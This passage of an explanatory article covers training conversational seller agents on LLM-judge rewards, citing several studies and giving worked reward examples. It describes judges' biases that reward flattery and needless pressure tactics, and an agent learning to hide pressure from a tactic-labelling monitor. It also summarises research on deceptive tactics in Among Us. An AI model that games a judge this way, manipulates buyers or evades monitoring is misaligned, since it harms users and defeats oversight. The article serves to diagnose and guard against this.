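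They do matter for training, where the poster is nearly always simulated. A judge can correctly report that a simulated Donovan accepted an offer, even though the real Donovan would have refused it. Good quality scores are no substitute either. Among ten newer models in the debate task, DeepSeek-v4-pro had the highest quality score, but GPT-5.1 had the highest effect score.

Dialogue quality and task success were much less closely related in Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), *ToolTurns*, where agents used software tools to answer an initial request and two follow-ups. One set of scores rated dialogue quality by consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. Another recorded whether the agent fully met each request. The rankings of nine models on these two sets of scores correlated at only 0.23.

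| Model | Rank for dialogue quality | Requests met | Rank for requests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1 | 56.3% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 69.6% | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 67.9% | 2 |

GPT-5.4-mini led the quality ranking partly because it made the fewest tool calls of any model. In one conversation, it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality despite failing all three requests. A seller who writes short, tidy messages and gives up early could get a similar score.

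The correlation of 0.23 is imprecise because it comes from only nine models. Without GPT-5.4-mini, it would be about 0.64. But the benchmark has 2,620 problems with three requests each, so the 13-point difference in success between GPT-5.4-mini and Opus is unlikely to be due to chance. Human raters agreed moderately with the quality scores (a weighted kappa of 0.53), but those scores still ranked GPT-5.4-mini first.

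A weakness of ToolTurns is that the same language model judged both quality and success. The model's judgements of success agreed better with people's (kappa of 0.68), but checking success with a program would give stronger evidence.

### How a score becomes a training reward

When researchers train an agent on a judge's scores, a common procedure has four steps:

1. The agent writes several replies to the same message.
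2. The judge scores each reply.
3. A program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the agent so that replies with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose an agent writes four replies to Donovan's $14 offer, all asking for $18. The two that include a compliment score 6, and the other two score 5. After the third step, the complimentary replies have a value of 1 and the plain ones −1, so training makes compliments more common even though the price is the same. If the scores had been 5.1 and 5.0, the values would still have been 1 and −1. A small but consistent bias in the judge's scores can therefore have a large effect over thousands of repetitions, without any intent to flatter or any information about what the judge rewards.

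In Sotopia-RL, GPT-4o reads the finished dialogue and rewards each reply on several dimensions, so an early question can earn credit for a sale ten turns later. But a judge that knows the ending may also show outcome bias, giving ordinary replies too much credit when the conversation succeeds.

In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) reward planning and wording separately. Their agent first writes a private strategy for its next turn, then a reply that follows it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplies four kinds of score.

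| What Claude scores | Range |
|---|---|
| Goal completion before and after the reply | 0 to 10 |
| How closely the reply follows the strategy | 1 to 5 |
| How far the strategy is likely to advance the goal | 0 to 5 |
| Whether the strategy states both how to behave and what the turn should achieve | 0 to 2 |

The reward for progress depends on how much room is left. If s is the goal score before the reply and g is the change, the reward is:

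r = (1 + g/(10 − s))/2 when the score rises or stays the same

r = (1 + g/s)/2 when it falls

If Benjamin's reply raises his score from 4 to 7, the reward is (1 + 3/6)/2, or 0.75. If it lowers the score from 4 to 3, the reward is (1 − 1/4)/2, or about 0.38. The program then reduces the reward if the reply repeats phrases from the agent's previous message.

The program gives a reply this progress reward only when the goal scores of the alternative replies vary enough. If the scores are nearly equal, it instead rewards the replies that follow the strategy most closely. Wang, Chong and colleagues do this because a judge's scores vary a little even between almost identical dialogues, and training on that noise would teach the agent nothing useful.

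The drawback is that the agent earns points for carrying out tactics precisely when the judge rates the replies' progress as similar. If the strategy calls for a deadline, the reply with the clearest deadline may win, even if Donovan has all week. The strategy's scores should discourage pointless deadlines, since they include its likely effect and the progress made by a reply based on it. But the same judge rates both, so if it overrates deadlines, it could reward the strategy as well as the reply.

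The method raised the agent's goal completion score on SOTOPIA's hard subset to 7.65, compared with 7.23 for a version trained only on progress towards the goal. GPT-4o gave these scores, so the agent did not simply learn to satisfy Claude. In a related test, removing the reward for following the strategy lowered the goal score by 0.13. Three linguistics graduate students also preferred the agent's strategies and replies to those of two versions trained in separate stages, but they judged only the text.

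### What training has been shown to do

An automated judge's scores can overstate how much training improved an agent. In SOTOPIA-π, the gap between GPT-4's scores and people's grew with training, and in Sotopia-RL, people gave the trained agent much lower goal scores than GPT-4o did. People still found some improvement in both studies, so the training did more than raise the judges' scores.

Training is expected to make agents display more tactics, but these experiments don't demonstrate that. The closest evidence comes from nine SOTOPIA-π conversations in which an agent tried to talk someone out of injuring a third person. The best agent suggested 2.9 alternatives on average, compared with 0.2 for untrained Mistral and 1.2 for GPT-4. But untrained Mistral often barely took part in the conversation, and the extra suggestions may have helped. To show that training rewards tactics that serve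 no purpose, researchers would have to find that tactics became more common while results didn't improve.

### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is to keep some outcomes out of the training process. A team training a seller agent could set aside a group of buyers, including real people, and record the prices they pay. The team should not use those prices in the reward or to choose the judge. If the team repeatedly picks the version of the agent that does best with these buyers, it will need a new group for the final test.

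People should also rate new dialogues after training, because a judge whose scores matched theirs on the old agent's replies may not match them on the new agent's. These new ratings can reveal that the judge's scores have become too high, as they did in SOTOPIA-π, but they can't reveal errors that the raters and the judge share.

A cheaper check is to use a different automated judge for the final test. In the hotel and restaurant study, people who chose a winner matched the judges 83.2% of the time when the two judges agreed, compared with 76.3% overall. Agreement between judges is therefore useful evidence of what people will prefer, but not of results.

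Researchers should also count tactics during training and compare the counts with outcomes. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this in a version of the game Among Us, where "imposters" secretly eliminate other players. Two of the researchers defined 23 deceptive tactics from recorded games, and a language model labelled these tactics in new games almost as consistently as the two people did. The team could then compare the tactics of winners and losers.

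Behaving like an ordinary player was the tactic that most clearly separated winning models from losing ones, and it works best when nobody notices it. Some successful models relied on it and others on false statements in discussion, so no single mix of tactics was necessary for winning.

For a seller agent, the monitoring might produce figures like these invented ones:

| Training step | Judge's score | Tactics per reply | Average gain with held-out buyers |
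|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | $0.28 |
| 500 | 6.8 | 0.7 | $0.35 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.6 | $0.34 |
| 1,500 | 8.0 | 2.3 | $0.22 |

The judge's score and the seller's gain rise together until step 500. After that, the score keeps rising while the gain stalls and then falls, so the researcher should return to the earlier agent and read the replies that received the extra points.

Subtracting points for each tactic would also penalize useful ones, such as asking when Donovan needs the tracker. An agent trained that way might also learn to phrase its pressure so that the labelling model misses it. It is safer to keep the tactic count out of the reward and correct the judge by adding examples of elaborate replies that lost money and plain replies that made money.
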